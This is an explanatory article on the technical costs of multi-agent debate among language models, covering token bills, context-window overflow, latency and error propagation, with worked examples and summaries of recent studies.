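# Technical hurdles in multi-agent debate: cost, delay, spreading errors and shared mistakes

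## How a multi-agent debate works

In multi-agent debate, several copies of a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, answer the same question separately, read one another's answers and then revise their own. Each copy is called an agent, and a round is one pass in which every agent writes one answer. The procedure requires no retraining or access to the model's internals, so anyone who can send a model text and get text back can run a debate.

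A language model usually picks each next piece of text partly at random, so two copies that receive the same question may reason differently and sometimes reach different answers. When their answers to a factual or mathematical question conflict, at least one is wrong, and in a debate, an agent that sees the other's solution may find the mistake. A model that only rereads its own work may be less likely to find it. *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (2023) introduced the term "degeneration of thought" for this weakness, in which a model that has become confident in a solution produces no new line of reasoning when it reflects further, even if the solution is wrong.

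The version that became standard also dates from 2023, when Du, Li and colleagues published *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. They worked mainly with gpt-3.5-turbo, a model behind ChatGPT at the time. Debate among three agents raised accuracy from 67 to 82 percent on 100 arithmetic problems and from 77 to 85 percent on 100 grade-school word problems. In some debates, the agents all started with wrong answers but ended on the right one, which a vote among their first answers could not have produced.

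Related designs have since been sold to customers. xAI, which makes the Grok models, lets a customer set 4 or 16 agents to discuss one query, after which a leader agent writes the answer, according to its documentation page *Multi Agent* (updated November 2026). The agents also search the web and specialise in parts of the task, so the product resembles the research procedure only loosely.

### The standard procedure

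A debate starts with each agent answering the question without seeing the other agents' answers. The agents are usually instructed to explain their reasoning and to put the final answer in a fixed form, such as a number in a box, so that a program can extract it.

The agents then exchange responses. A program copies each agent's response, including its reasoning, into the other agents' prompts (the text a model receives before it writes). Each copied response is called a peer message. With three agents, each one reads two peer messages.

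The prompt then asks every agent for a new answer. For word problems, Du and colleagues introduced this request with the phrase "Using the solutions from other agents as additional information" and repeated the problem. Prompts that made agents hold on more firmly to their own solutions led to longer debates and better final answers. The agents can repeat the exchange and revision any number of times. Du and colleagues mostly stopped at two rounds because of the expense, and on arithmetic they saw little gain beyond four.

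Finally, the group needs a single answer. Du and colleagues relied on the agents to converge, which they usually did, though the procedure doesn't guarantee it. Later experimenters generally add a majority vote on the agents' last-round answers, and *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) treats that vote as part of the standard method. In practice, "majority" often means the most common answer, even if fewer than half of the agents gave it.

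Papers count rounds differently, which can confuse comparisons. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) ran a version of the procedure with three copies of one model. They count the separate answers as round 0, so each agent answers four times in what they call a three-round debate.

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. An agent's input tokens make up the question, the instructions and the peer messages it reads. Its output tokens make up the text it writes, and providers usually price the two separately. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can hold at once, counting both input and output. Du and colleagues ran into this limit with larger groups, so they had ChatGPT summarize the peer messages before passing them on.

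### One question, three agents

One of the word problems in the transcripts of Du and colleagues concerns a concert. Courtney reports an audience of 48, and Kelly says, correctly, that this overstates the true number by 20 percent. How many people came? The answer is 40, because 48 is 120 percent of 40. The tempting mistake is to take 20 percent off 48, which gives 38.4, or 38 after rounding. Suppose that three agents debate the problem for two rounds:

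| Agent | Round 1 | Round 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 40 | none |
| B | 38 | 40 | corrective flip |
| C | 40 | 38 | harmful flip |

Agent B reads two solutions that start from 1.2x = 48, finds that it took the percentage of the wrong number, and changes its answer to 40. This change from a wrong answer to a right one is a corrective flip. Agent C reads B's subtraction, adopts it and gives up its right answer, which is a harmful flip. The vote is two to one for 40 both before and after the exchange, so a score that records only the group's answer would show no effect, even though two of the three agents changed their answers.

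Raw counts of flips mislead, as *Beyond Answer Sharing* (2026) points out, because a group with more right agents has more opportunities for harmful flips, and a group with more wrong agents has more opportunities for corrective ones. The table shows one flip of each kind, but the corrective rate is one in one, since the only wrong agent switched to the right answer, while the harmful rate is one in two, since one of the two right agents switched to a wrong answer.

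This run is invented, but both kinds of flip occur in the real transcripts. In the recorded debate on the concert problem, two agents first answered 40 and 38. In the second round, the agent that had answered 40 wrote that the other solution was incorrect, then multiplied 48 by 0.8 and arrived at 38. Both agents gave 38 from then on. Researchers call it wrong unanimity when all agents give the same wrong answer.

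In a problem about hotel laundry, by contrast, the debate corrected an error. One agent counted two pillowcases per room instead of four, which led to a total of 720 pieces for 80 rooms. After reading the other agent's count, it switched to the correct total of 1,200. In a third transcript, on a multiple-choice problem about the numbers on a cube, three agents began with three different answers, and the two that were wrong switched to the correct answer in the second round.

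### What varies from one debate to another

*Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviews 141 studies and identifies 151 distinct designs. It defines debate as an exchange in which two or more AI agents work on the same task and can put forward opposing arguments over several rounds. This definition excludes a single agent reviewing its own work and one-way feedback from one agent to another.

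Besides setting the numbers of agents and rounds, an experimenter must decide which agents can read each other's messages. In 72 percent of the designs, every agent can read every other agent's messages. Alternatives include a ring, in which messages pass from neighbour to neighbour; a star, in which one central agent collects all messages; and separate groups that exchange only summaries. Most designs (86 percent) pass messages on word for word.

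Agents write simultaneously in 47 percent of debate designs and take turns in 42 percent, while most of the rest mix the two. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, compared both arrangements by having GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash assign blame in 1,000 everyday quarrels from a Reddit forum. In the synchronous debates, the models wrote their verdicts separately and saw the others' only afterwards. In the round-robin debates, the second model saw the first one's verdict before giving its own, even in the opening round. Both kinds of debate ended when the models agreed or after four rounds.

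The arrangement changed how the models behaved. In synchronous debates, GPT-4.1 abandoned its first verdict in only 0.6 to 3.1 percent of cases, depending on its opponent, but in round-robin debates its verdicts depended strongly on those already given. Speaking in turn also means that the first round no longer provides independent answers to compare with the outcome.

Designs also differ in how they reach a decision. The group decides in 52 percent of them, and a judge decides in 39 percent. The judge is usually another model that reads the debate, and some of the designs with a judge also assign the debaters opposing sides. A group may vote, or it may follow a consensus rule and keep discussing until enough agents accept one answer. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) tested three consensus rules, which required agreement from more than half of the agents, more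 than 66 percent, or all of them. It also tested four kinds of vote: one vote each, a ranking of all the answers, approval of as many answers as an agent likes, and a budget of 25 points to divide among the answers. If a vote was tied, the agents went another round. Approval voting failed to produce a decision in 59 percent of cases, because the agents, copies of Llama 3 8B, often approved every answer.

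Finally, the agents in a debate may run on the same model or on different ones. Of the designs that Motger and colleagues reviewed, about 82 percent use copies of a single model within a debate and 28 percent use a mix of models. The shares overlap because some designs try both.

### The two-sided debate of 2018

An older proposal, also called debate, has a different purpose. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a game for supervising AI systems on tasks too hard for a person to judge directly. Two agents receive a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. One agent's win is the other's loss, and the agents learn by playing against copies of themselves.

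The scheme depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that holds, honest argument should win, and the judge can rule on questions well beyond their own ability. Irving and colleagues supported the idea with a result from complexity theory. If the debaters play perfectly, a judge who can only make quick checks could settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. They presented this as an analogy, since real judges and trained models fall short of those conditions.

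"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of choosing a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge has to assess only this line of argument and can ignore everything else about the two places. Alice would have lost if she had switched her answer to Hawaii halfway through.

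In the peer debate of Du and colleagues, by contrast, agents are meant to switch to better answers. Peer debate also needs no human judge and runs each time someone wants an answer, whereas Irving and colleagues meant their game chiefly for training, after which an agent could answer without a debate. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) continued their work with free-text debates in which debaters quoted evidence and judges stated probabilities, so that a judge who had learned little could report low confidence.

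### Separating debate from extra work

Three agents that debate for two rounds write six answers, while a single agent writes one. If the debate gives better results, the gain may therefore come mostly from the extra attempts rather than from the exchange of messages. Researchers use two kinds of comparison to separate these effects.

One is a comparison with self-consistency, which Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the year before peer debate appeared. It draws several independent answers from one model and takes the most common. For m answers a₁, …, aₘ, the result is

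â = arg maxₐ Σᵢ 1[aᵢ = a],

where 1[aᵢ = a] equals 1 if the i-th answer is a, and 0 otherwise. The formula simply counts the votes for each candidate a and returns the one with the most. The method works if correct lines of reasoning agree on their result more often than faulty ones do. With 40 samples per question it raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on grade-school word problems from 56.5 to 74.4 percent, without any agent reading another. It does require answers that a program can recognise as the same, which suits numbers and multiple-choice letters better than essays. A debate among copies of one model that stopped after its first round and took a vote would be self-consistency, with one sample per agent.

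A fair comparison between debate and independent sampling must also give both methods the same budget, and the result can depend on whether that budget is measured in answers, tokens or time. A debate with three agents and two rounds produces as many answers as six independent samples, but it uses more input tokens because the agents read each other's messages. It can also take longer, because the second round has to wait for the first, while all six samples can run at the same time.

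The other comparison is the reflection control, in which agents revise their own answers for as many rounds as in the debate without seeing one another's. Batra and colleagues send each agent the same message as in the debate, but with the other agents' responses removed. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) justifies such a control by noting that reconsidering an answer without outside feedback can make it worse. In the concert example, agent C might have dropped its correct answer of 40 on a second look even without B's message. Batra and colleagues therefore report each effect of debate as a difference from reflection.

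### The four hurdles

A debate uses many more tokens than a single answer because its agents write several times and read one another's messages. It also takes longer because each agent must wait for the messages it has to read before it can revise its answer. Agents can correct one another's mistakes, but they can also adopt them, so a single error may spread through the group. Agents with similar training also tend to settle on the same wrong answer, which leaves no disagreement to expose the error.

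## What a debate costs in tokens and context

A language model keeps no memory between requests, so each time an agent revises its answer, the program running the debate has to resend the question, the instructions and the other agents' messages. Providers charge for the tokens a model reads as well as those it writes, and in a debate an agent soon reads more than it writes. The resent text also takes up room in the context window, which leaves the agent less space for its own reasoning.

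### The token bill

Suppose that N agents debate for R rounds, that the question and its instructions are q tokens long, and that every answer is m tokens long. Each agent writes one answer per round, so the output is

NRm tokens.

On the input side, each of the N × R requests contains the question, which adds up to NRq tokens. From the second round on, each agent also reads the whole previous round, which means N answers including its own. That comes to N × N × m tokens per exchange, and a debate of R rounds has R − 1 exchanges. The total input is therefore

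NRq + N²(R − 1)m tokens.

A debate among three agents over three rounds, with a 200-token question and 500-token answers, produces nine answers, or 4,500 output tokens. The agents read the question nine times, which takes 1,800 input tokens. Each agent also reads all three answers from the previous round in rounds two and three, which adds 9,000 tokens and brings the input to 10,800. Self-consistency with nine independent samples also produces 4,500 output tokens but needs only 1,800 input tokens, one-sixth as many as the debate.

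The squared term makes token use grow quickly as groups get larger, because each new agent reads everyone else's answers and adds one that everyone else must read. Ten agents write 15,000 tokens over three rounds and read 106,000. Thirty independent samples would also write 15,000 tokens but read only 6,000.

Some programs pass on the full transcript instead of the last round alone. In round r, each agent then reads N(r − 1) earlier answers, and the second term of the input grows to N²mR(R − 1)/2. The number of rounds now enters as a square too, so long debates suffer most:

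| Debate | Written | Read, previous round only | Read, full transcript | Read by as many independent samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 agents, 3 rounds | 4,500 | 10,800 | 15,300 | 1,800 |
| 3 agents, 5 rounds | 7,500 | 21,000 | 48,000 | 3,000 |
| 5 agents, 3 rounds | 7,500 | 28,000 | 40,500 | 3,000 |
| 10 agents, 3 rounds | 15,000 | 106,000 | 156,000 | 6,000 |

Dividing a debate's total tokens by those of the same number of independent samples shows what drives the extra cost. If agents read only the previous round, the ratio is

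1 + N × (R − 1)/R × m/(m + q).

With the full transcript, a debate uses 1 + N × (R − 1)/2 × m/(m + q) times as many tokens as N × R samples. The fraction m/(m + q) is the answer's share of the combined length of question and answer. For a short question with a long answer, it is close to 1, and three agents in three rounds use up to 3 times as many tokens as nine samples, or up to 4 times with the full transcript. For a long document with a one-word answer, the fraction is close to 0, and the debate uses hardly more tokens than the samples.

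Letting each agent read messages from only a few others avoids the squared term. If each of ten agents read only its own last answer and those of two neighbours, the group would read 36,000 tokens instead of 106,000. Most published designs still let every agent read all the others' messages.

### Measured bills

Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, compared the token use of debate and independent sampling on 23 open-weight models with 0.6 to 109 billion parameters. For each model, they ran debates with three agents and three rounds, drew nine independent samples on the same questions, and counted the tokens in every stored conversation. The debates produced 1.06 times as many output tokens as sampling but used roughly ten times as many input tokens. In total, they used 3.4 times as many tokens, with no gain in accuracy over a vote among the samples.

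These agents kept the full transcript, and the formula comes close to the measurement. For the example's 200-token question and 500-token answers, it gives 3.1 times the total tokens and 8.5 times the input tokens. The measured ratio ranged from 2.3 on arithmetic expressions to 4.1 on biographies of computer scientists, where the request is short and the answer long. The ratio for biographies exceeded the formula's ceiling of 4 because the debating agents wrote 26 percent more than the independent ones.

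The formula also assumes that answers stay the same length, which isn't always true. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, Ferreira and colleagues let reasoning models think at length before answering. The debates then wrote only about 0.6 times as many tokens as the samples, because agents in later rounds started from their peers' answers and finished early. This partly offset the extra tokens the agents had to read.

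For a bill in dollars, Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026), in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, ran Llama 3.1 8B on MuSiQue, a test whose questions require facts from several passages. The passages take up about 2,000 tokens and go into every request. In their debate, two agents each write an opening answer, a rebuttal and a closing statement, after which a moderator gives a verdict. That makes seven requests per question:

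| Method | Requests | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost per question | Cost of 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 1 | 2,000 | 9 | $0.00044 | $4.42 |
| Vote among three answers | 3 | 6,000 | 26 | $0.00133 | $13.26 |
| Debate | 7 | 14,000 | 518 | $0.00319 | $31.94 |

The debate cost 2.4 times as much as the vote, mostly because it sent the passages seven times rather than three. Seven independent answers would have cost about $0.0031, almost as much as the debate. When the question is long and the answers are short, having agents read each other's answers adds little to the cost.

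The debate used somewhat more tokens than the table suggests, because Hu and colleagues estimated the input at a flat 2,000 tokens per request and added nothing for the peer messages. Given their limits on message length, the peer messages could have added at most about 2,800 tokens per question, a fifth of the estimated input. Debates that ended in a wrong answer were also longer, with a median of 547 output tokens, compared with 475 for those that ended in a right answer.

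Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested three debate methods on nine models and 13 datasets in *M3MAD-Bench*, and recorded input and output tokens separately. On Llama 3.1 8B and on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that also reads images, the debates used substantially more tokens than a single agent, but accuracy improved little. The extra input came mainly from the accumulated debate history, and the extra output from having several agents write. Their version of the standard debate had only three agents and two rounds. With the lengths from the worked example, the formula still gives 8,700 tokens for it, against 3,500 for the five independent samples they compared it with.

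Bills rise much further when agents can use tools, probably because they call the tools repeatedly. In *Multimodal Collaborative Debate for Zero-Shot Time Series Reasoning*, Trirat, Kwak and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 mini answer questions about series of measurements, such as stock prices and weather records, using data lookup and a program that runs code. A single agent with these tools used about 33,000 tokens per question, and a debate with the same tools used about 82,000. Their own design, which gives the text, the charts and the numbers to separate agents and has reviewers check the agents' claims, used 77,000. The researchers put its usual cost at $0.033 per question.

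Reviewing used most of that design's tokens. Cutting the reviewers from three to one saved about 45 percent of the tokens, with a moderate loss of accuracy. Debate rounds beyond the second used 13 to 35 percent more tokens without consistent gains. Trirat and colleagues recommend the system for offline analysis in which errors have serious consequences, rather than for answering large numbers of requests.

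### Prices and caching

The dollar figures for Llama 3.1 8B rest on equal prices for input and output, $0.22 per million tokens each on Amazon Bedrock in March 2026. Many providers charge less for input than for output, which favours debate, since its extra tokens are nearly all input. The cost of a debate is the input times the input price plus the output times the output price. For the worked example with three rounds, the cost relative to the same number of independent samples changes as follows:

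| Output price ÷ input price | 3 agents, previous round | 3 agents, full transcript | 10 agents, previous round | 10 agents, full transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 5.8 | 8.1 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 3.3 |

Cheap input therefore reduces the surcharge but does not remove it. In *Think More or Read More?*, Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026) varied the same ratio between 1 and 4 in experiments with small open models. As input became cheaper, the most accurate group size for a given budget increased. For Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with ten options each, a single agent still gave the best accuracy for the money at every ratio.

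Prompt caching can lower the input price further. The provider stores the model's processing of the start of a prompt and charges less when a later request starts with exactly the same text. Independent samples benefit fully because their prompts are identical. A debate can reuse the cached question, but the peer messages are new in every round.

How much the agents can share depends on the layout of the prompt. If every agent received the previous round as one identical block directly after the question, the first request would be billed at full price for that block and the others could reuse it at a discount. In the worked example, the input billed at full price would fall from 10,800 tokens to 3,200, and with ten agents from 106,000 to 10,200. The squared term would then apply only to the discounted tokens. The standard prompt prevents this because it presents an agent's own answer separately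 from those of its peers, so the text differs between agents soon after the question. Agents that start at the same time may also miss the discount because the text has not been stored yet.

Caching makes it cheaper to keep the full transcript. An agent's prompt in the third round can begin with everything it read in the second, so the older messages qualify for the caching discount and only the latest ones are charged at full price.

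Hu and colleagues left caching out of their estimate, though they expected it to cut the input cost meaningfully. Their passages are well suited to caching if they come first in every prompt. At best, caching would make reused text free. The input tokens billed would then fall to 2,000 for both the vote and the debate, from 6,000 and 14,000 respectively. The debate would still cost about 1.2 times as much as the vote because its output is longer.

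### Reading room and thinking room

A discount on input doesn't enlarge the context window. Every peer message still takes up space that the agent could have used for its own reasoning, and Nguyen and colleagues developed a theory of how large a group should be under this constraint. They assume that an agent has W tokens for everything it reads and writes. It reads the question (q tokens), some fixed instructions (c tokens) and one message of m tokens from each of its N − 1 peers. What remains for thinking is

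g = W − q − c − (N − 1)m.

Each additional agent takes m tokens away from the thinking room of all the others.

To find out how much thinking room matters, they cut off a single agent's answers at lengths from 64 to 4,096 tokens and measured its accuracy at each. The results follow an S-shaped curve. With too little room an agent breaks off before reaching a result and scores close to zero. Accuracy then climbs steeply around the usual length of a solution and levels off, since extra room is of no use to an agent that has finished. They describe this ability with the function

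β(g) = p_max × g^κ / (g^κ + g₀^κ),

in which p_max is the accuracy with unlimited room, g₀ is the room at which an agent reaches half of that accuracy, and κ sets the steepness. For Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, p_max is 87.4 percent, g₀ is 256 tokens and κ is 6.9. The formula then gives an accuracy of about 1 percent with 128 tokens of room, 44 percent with 256 and 87 percent with 512. The midpoint has a natural meaning, because the model's median solution to these problems is 264 tokens long.

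The curve's shape matters to the argument. Earlier theoretical work used a curve that rises fastest at the start and then flattens, so even a very short answer earns some credit. Nguyen and colleagues fitted both curves with one measured length left out, then predicted the result at that length. The S-shaped curve missed by 3.6 percentage points and the older one by 11.7.

The next step is from one agent to a vote. A vote goes wrong when one particular mistake attracts more votes than the right answer, so the theory tracks the gap between the two. Let c_w be the share of an agent's wrong answers that fall on its most common mistake. The chance of that mistake is (1 − β)c_w, and the agent's edge is

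δ = β − (1 − β)c_w.

If δ is negative, a single agent is more likely to give the most common wrong answer than the right one, and adding votes makes the group more likely to be wrong.

Now score each vote +1 if it is right, −1 if it is the favourite mistake and 0 otherwise. The average score of the group has the mean δ. Its variance is σ²/N_eff, where σ² is the variance of a single vote and N_eff is the effective number of agents, N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ), which falls short of N when agents tend to be wrong on the same questions. The right answer wins if the average score is above zero. Treating that average as normally distributed gives the probability

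A(N) ≈ Φ(δ√N_eff / σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ held constant, the best group size is the one that maximises the index δ√N_eff. More agents raise √N_eff, but they also shrink the thinking room and with it δ.

The fitted values for Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K show how abruptly the balance tips. The table assumes a window of 2,000 tokens, a question of 128, instructions of 64 and messages of 320, with an error correlation ρ of 0.36 and c_w at about 0.4:

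| Agents | Thinking room | Accuracy of one agent | Edge δ | √N_eff | Index δ√N_eff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,808 | 87% | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 1,488 | 87% | 0.82 | 1.21 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1,168 | 87% | 0.82 | 1.32 | 1.09 |
| 4 | 848 | 87% | 0.82 | 1.39 | 1.14 |
| 5 | 528 | 87% | 0.82 | 1.43 | 1.17 |
| 6 | 208 | 17% | −0.16 | 1.46 | −0.24 |

With up to five agents, reading the other agents' messages barely lowers accuracy, because each agent still has twice the tokens it typically needs for its solution. A sixth agent's message leaves each agent only 208 tokens, less than the length of a typical solution, and accuracy drops sharply. If N can be fractional, the index peaks at about 4.9, the best size Nguyen and colleagues give in their example with this model and test.

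According to the formula, the best group size falls as errors become more correlated, since an extra vote then adds less. It grows with the window, but more slowly than the number of messages the window could hold. The trade-off disappears if the window is very large or if reading uses none of the room for writing (m = 0). Further agents then do no harm but add less and less, so in theory the largest group available is best.

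Nguyen and colleagues tested the theory on five models with 3 to 12 billion parameters and four sets of questions, with windows of 1,200 to 6,500 tokens, groups of up to eight agents and one round of revision. They estimated the curve and the correlations from single agents' answers, used the formula to choose a group size, and compared it with the size that performed best. Accuracy with the formula's group size was on average 1.4 percentage points lower than with the best size. It was 4.1 points lower when they always used one agent and 26.8 points lower when they always used the largest group. Searching for the best size through trial debates took up to 49 times as many input tokens and 11 times as many output tokens as using the formula, for the same number of questions. With a large enough budget for such trials, one search method did better than the formula.

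Two further experiments support the explanation that agents run out of room to think. Eight agents in a 1,200-token window have no thinking room left, so the experimenters normally allowed them a minimum of 64 tokens. When they raised this minimum above the typical solution length, accuracy recovered along the curve measured on single agents. The second experiment tested whether a long prompt distracts the model from the question. Moving the question from the beginning of the prompt to the end changed accuracy by less than one point on average and did not restore accuracy in the failing groups.

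The theory does less well on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions. For Gemma-3-12B, it predicted that a group would beat a single agent at almost every size and window, but no group did in the experiment. The curve for this case was extremely steep and was based on only seven measured lengths. The theory also holds c_w constant, which is a weakness because agents that finish tend to make the same mistakes, while agents that break off early make more varied ones. Re-estimating c_w for each group size changed the recommended size in 26 of 140 cases and reduced the average loss from 1.16 to 0.80 points.

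An independent sample reads no peer messages, so it keeps W − q − c tokens for thinking. Reading messages leaves an agent less room, so it helps only if it raises the accuracy the agent could reach with unlimited room by more than the lost room reduces accuracy. To measure that gain separately from the effect of lost room, Nguyen and colleagues gave agents 2,048 tokens for thinking whether or not they had read a peer's answer. Reading one raised Falcon3-7B's accuracy by 2.3 points on GSM8K and 4.1 on MMLU-Pro, but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's by 2.0 and 3.8.

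An effect of this size can't make up for a context window that is too small. With a 1,200-token window, debate scored 42 points lower than a vote among independent samples, or 13.7 points lower excluding the groups that were down to the minimum allowance. For Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, the gap was below one point at 6,000 tokens or more.

Windows this small are rare unless someone limits them to save money, and the models in these experiments needed only 137 to 478 tokens to reach half of their full accuracy. The best sizes found here are therefore a poor guide to current systems. The arithmetic still applies to reasoning models, whose solutions can run to tens of thousands of tokens and fill a much larger window just as quickly.

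### Transcripts that overflow the window

Ferreira and colleagues found this in their own experiments, where it spoiled runs of five of their 23 models. Those five reason at length before they answer and at first had context windows of only 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. As the transcript grew each round, it left some agents no room to write. The software returned an empty response without stopping the run, and the scoring program counted it as a wrong answer.

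The context window leaves little room even for answers of ordinary length. In the third round of a seven-agent debate with the full transcript, each agent has fourteen answers to read and one to write, so a window of 16,000 tokens allows fewer than 1,100 tokens per answer. For Qwen3.5-27B in groups of seven, 93 to 100 percent of final-round responses were empty on three of the five tasks.

The empty responses looked like wrong answers, which distorted the comparison between debate and sampling. In the original runs, debate was 1.84 percentage points behind a vote among independent samples. Leaving out the affected runs reduced the gap to 0.30 points. When Ferreira and colleagues repeated those runs with a window of about 131,000 tokens, the gap was 0.06 points, which is parity. In the most extreme case, Qwen3.5-27B's score on GPQA Diamond rose from 24 to 82 percent when its window grew from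 16,000 to 131,000 tokens.

The losses were tied to the size of the window rather than to the discussion. As the window grew, empty responses disappeared and accuracy rose steadily, but accuracy stayed flat for the two models whose answers had fit from the start. Final accuracy alone is not enough to show this, so a debate's score is hard to interpret without the share of empty responses.

A limit on output can also distort the comparison in the opposite direction. On GPQA Diamond, debate at first scored 3.2 points higher than sampling, though the difference was not statistically significant. The software had failed to recognise eight of the reasoning models by name and had limited them to 4,096 tokens per answer instead of 40,960. Independent samples often broke off mid-derivation, while debating agents could start from their peers' answers and reach a conclusion sooner. With the correct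 limit, some models' sampling scores rose by up to 34 points, and debate finished 0.6 points behind sampling, a difference that was also not statistically significant.

The larger allowance brought the first problem back. With three agents, the third-round prompts reached 100,000 to 112,000 tokens, or roughly 17,000 to 19,000 for each of the six earlier answers. The 131,072-token window then had room for only 19,000 to 31,000 tokens in the last answer, less than the allowance of 40,960.

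Ferreira and colleagues recommend a context window at least as large as the number of agents times the number of rounds times the token allowance per answer. This is more than a debate needs, since an agent in the last round of a debate with three agents and three rounds only has to fit seven answers, not nine. For the reasoning models on GPQA Diamond, the rule would require 368,640 tokens, almost three times the largest window they could run. If only the previous round were passed on, each agent would have to fit four answers, but at the full allowance those would still take up 163,840 tokens.

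## Why debates are slow

Each round of a debate must wait for the previous one, so three rounds take at least as long as writing three answers in sequence. Reading the other agents' messages adds to the delay, though usually far less than writing does. Most recent improvements in serving systems, the software that runs models on graphics processors (GPUs), speed up the reading.

### Waiting for the slowest agent

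Agents can work in parallel within a round, but the round lasts until the last of them has finished. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (2026) states this rule for its debates among three agents over five rounds: round r + 1 begins only after every agent has completed round r. If agent i needs tᵢᵣ seconds in round r, the debate takes

T = Σᵣ maxᵢ tᵢᵣ,

which is the sum of the slowest times in each round. Independent samples take only as long as the slowest of them all.

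Suppose that an answer takes 10 seconds nine times in ten and 40 seconds otherwise, which averages 13 seconds. All three agents finish in 10 seconds with a probability of 0.9³, or 0.729. In the other 27.1 percent of rounds, at least one agent takes 40 seconds and the rest wait for it. A round therefore averages

0.729 × 10 + 0.271 × 40 = 18.1 seconds,

and three rounds average 54.4 seconds. Nine parallel samples are more likely to include a slow answer, but they wait for it only once and average 28.4 seconds.

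If agents speak in turn, no two of them write at the same time, so the debate lasts as long as all its answers put together. With three agents and three rounds, that makes nine answers of 13 seconds, or 117 seconds:

| Debate | Agents write simultaneously | Agents speak in turn | As many samples in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 agents, 3 rounds | 54.4 s | 117 s | 28.4 s |
| 3 agents, 5 rounds | 90.7 s | 195 s | 33.8 s |
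| 5 agents, 3 rounds | 66.9 s | 195 s | 33.8 s |
| 10 agents, 3 rounds | 88.6 s | 390 s | 38.7 s |

In round-robin debates like those of Sachdeva and van Nuenen, even the opening round is slow because the agents take turns from the start. Having the agents write at the same time avoids this wait and reduces the influence of speaking order, but Motger and colleagues point out that it leaves more conflicting or redundant answers to reconcile afterwards.

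Summarising the agents' messages between rounds shortens the prompts but adds another wait. *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates* (2025) describes a design in which agents write simultaneously and another model then summarises their messages. The summariser can't start until the slowest agent has finished, and the next round can't start until the summary is done. If each summary took 13 seconds, two of them would lengthen the three-round debate from 54.4 to 80.4 seconds.

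Most of the delay in the example comes from the number of rounds. If the three agents instead went through a three-round reflection control and then voted, the program would wait only once, for the agent with the longest total time. The average delay would still be 50.9 seconds. Having the agents wait for one another in every round adds only 3.5 seconds.

The example also assumes that the times are independent, which favours the debate. A hard question may slow all the agents down. If all nine answers were always equally fast or equally slow, the debate would average 39 seconds and the samples 13, so the debate would take three times as long instead of 1.9 times.

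### Measured run times

Ferreira and colleagues timed their debates and samples on a workstation with two RTX 3090 GPUs. Each job consisted of 100 problems, or 40 people for the biographies, and the times are averages over their 23 models:

| Task | Single agent | Debate, 3 agents and 3 rounds | Nine samples | Debate relative to samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 4 min | 11 min | 8 min | 1.34 |
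| GSM8K | 6 min | 23 min | 18 min | 1.32 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 7 min | 27 min | 16 min | 1.74 |
| CommonsenseQA | 5 min | 21 min | 12 min | 1.82 |
| Biographies | 4 min | 17 min | 9 min | 1.95 |
| Average | 5 min | 20 min | 12 min | 1.61 |

These figures measure the time for a whole job, not the delay on one question. For each agent in each round, the software sent all the problems to the model in one batch. A GPU can work on many answers at once, so nine samples took only about 2.4 times as long as one. Batching also keeps the GPU busy with other problems while a slow answer finishes, so a person waiting for a single debate may see a larger gap than 1.6.

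*Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) reports that debates fixed at five rounds took a median of 42.2 seconds per question on GSM8K and 52.5 seconds on MMLU. Medians don't show the slowest cases, which matter to anyone running a service. In the worked example, 18 percent of three-round debates take 90 seconds or more and 2 percent take the full 120 seconds, while parallel samples never take more than 40 seconds.

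Adding one round of debate can double the wait. *MADIAVE* (2025) tested debate on inferring product attributes that a listing doesn't state. Two rounds took 1.78 to 2.62 times as long as one and raised accuracy by 0.99 to 4.61 percentage points, depending on the model. Weaker models gained more accuracy per extra second, with 1.30 points for Phi-3.5-Vision and 1.19 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, compared with 0.41 for GPT-4o and 0.12 for o1.

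The kind of model also greatly affects the delay. Instruct models start answering right away, while reasoning models first write out a long train of thought. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) put the time per response at 0.3 to 1 second for instruct models on a local GPU and 3 to 15 seconds for reasoning models with a low thinking budget. They estimate that a three-round debate among 30 agents would take tens of seconds on a small instruct model with 7 to 8 billion parameters, but minutes on a frontier reasoning model.

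That estimate assumes that the small model's answers are batched and the reasoning model's answers run one after another. Ninety answers of 3 to 15 seconds each take between 4.5 and 22.5 minutes. If the 30 reasoning agents ran in parallel at the same speeds, three rounds would take at most 45 seconds. Much of the difference therefore comes from how the answers are scheduled rather than from the models. Bertalanič and Fortuna offer their figures for rough planning and did not time the two debates against each other.

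### Reading, writing and the KV cache

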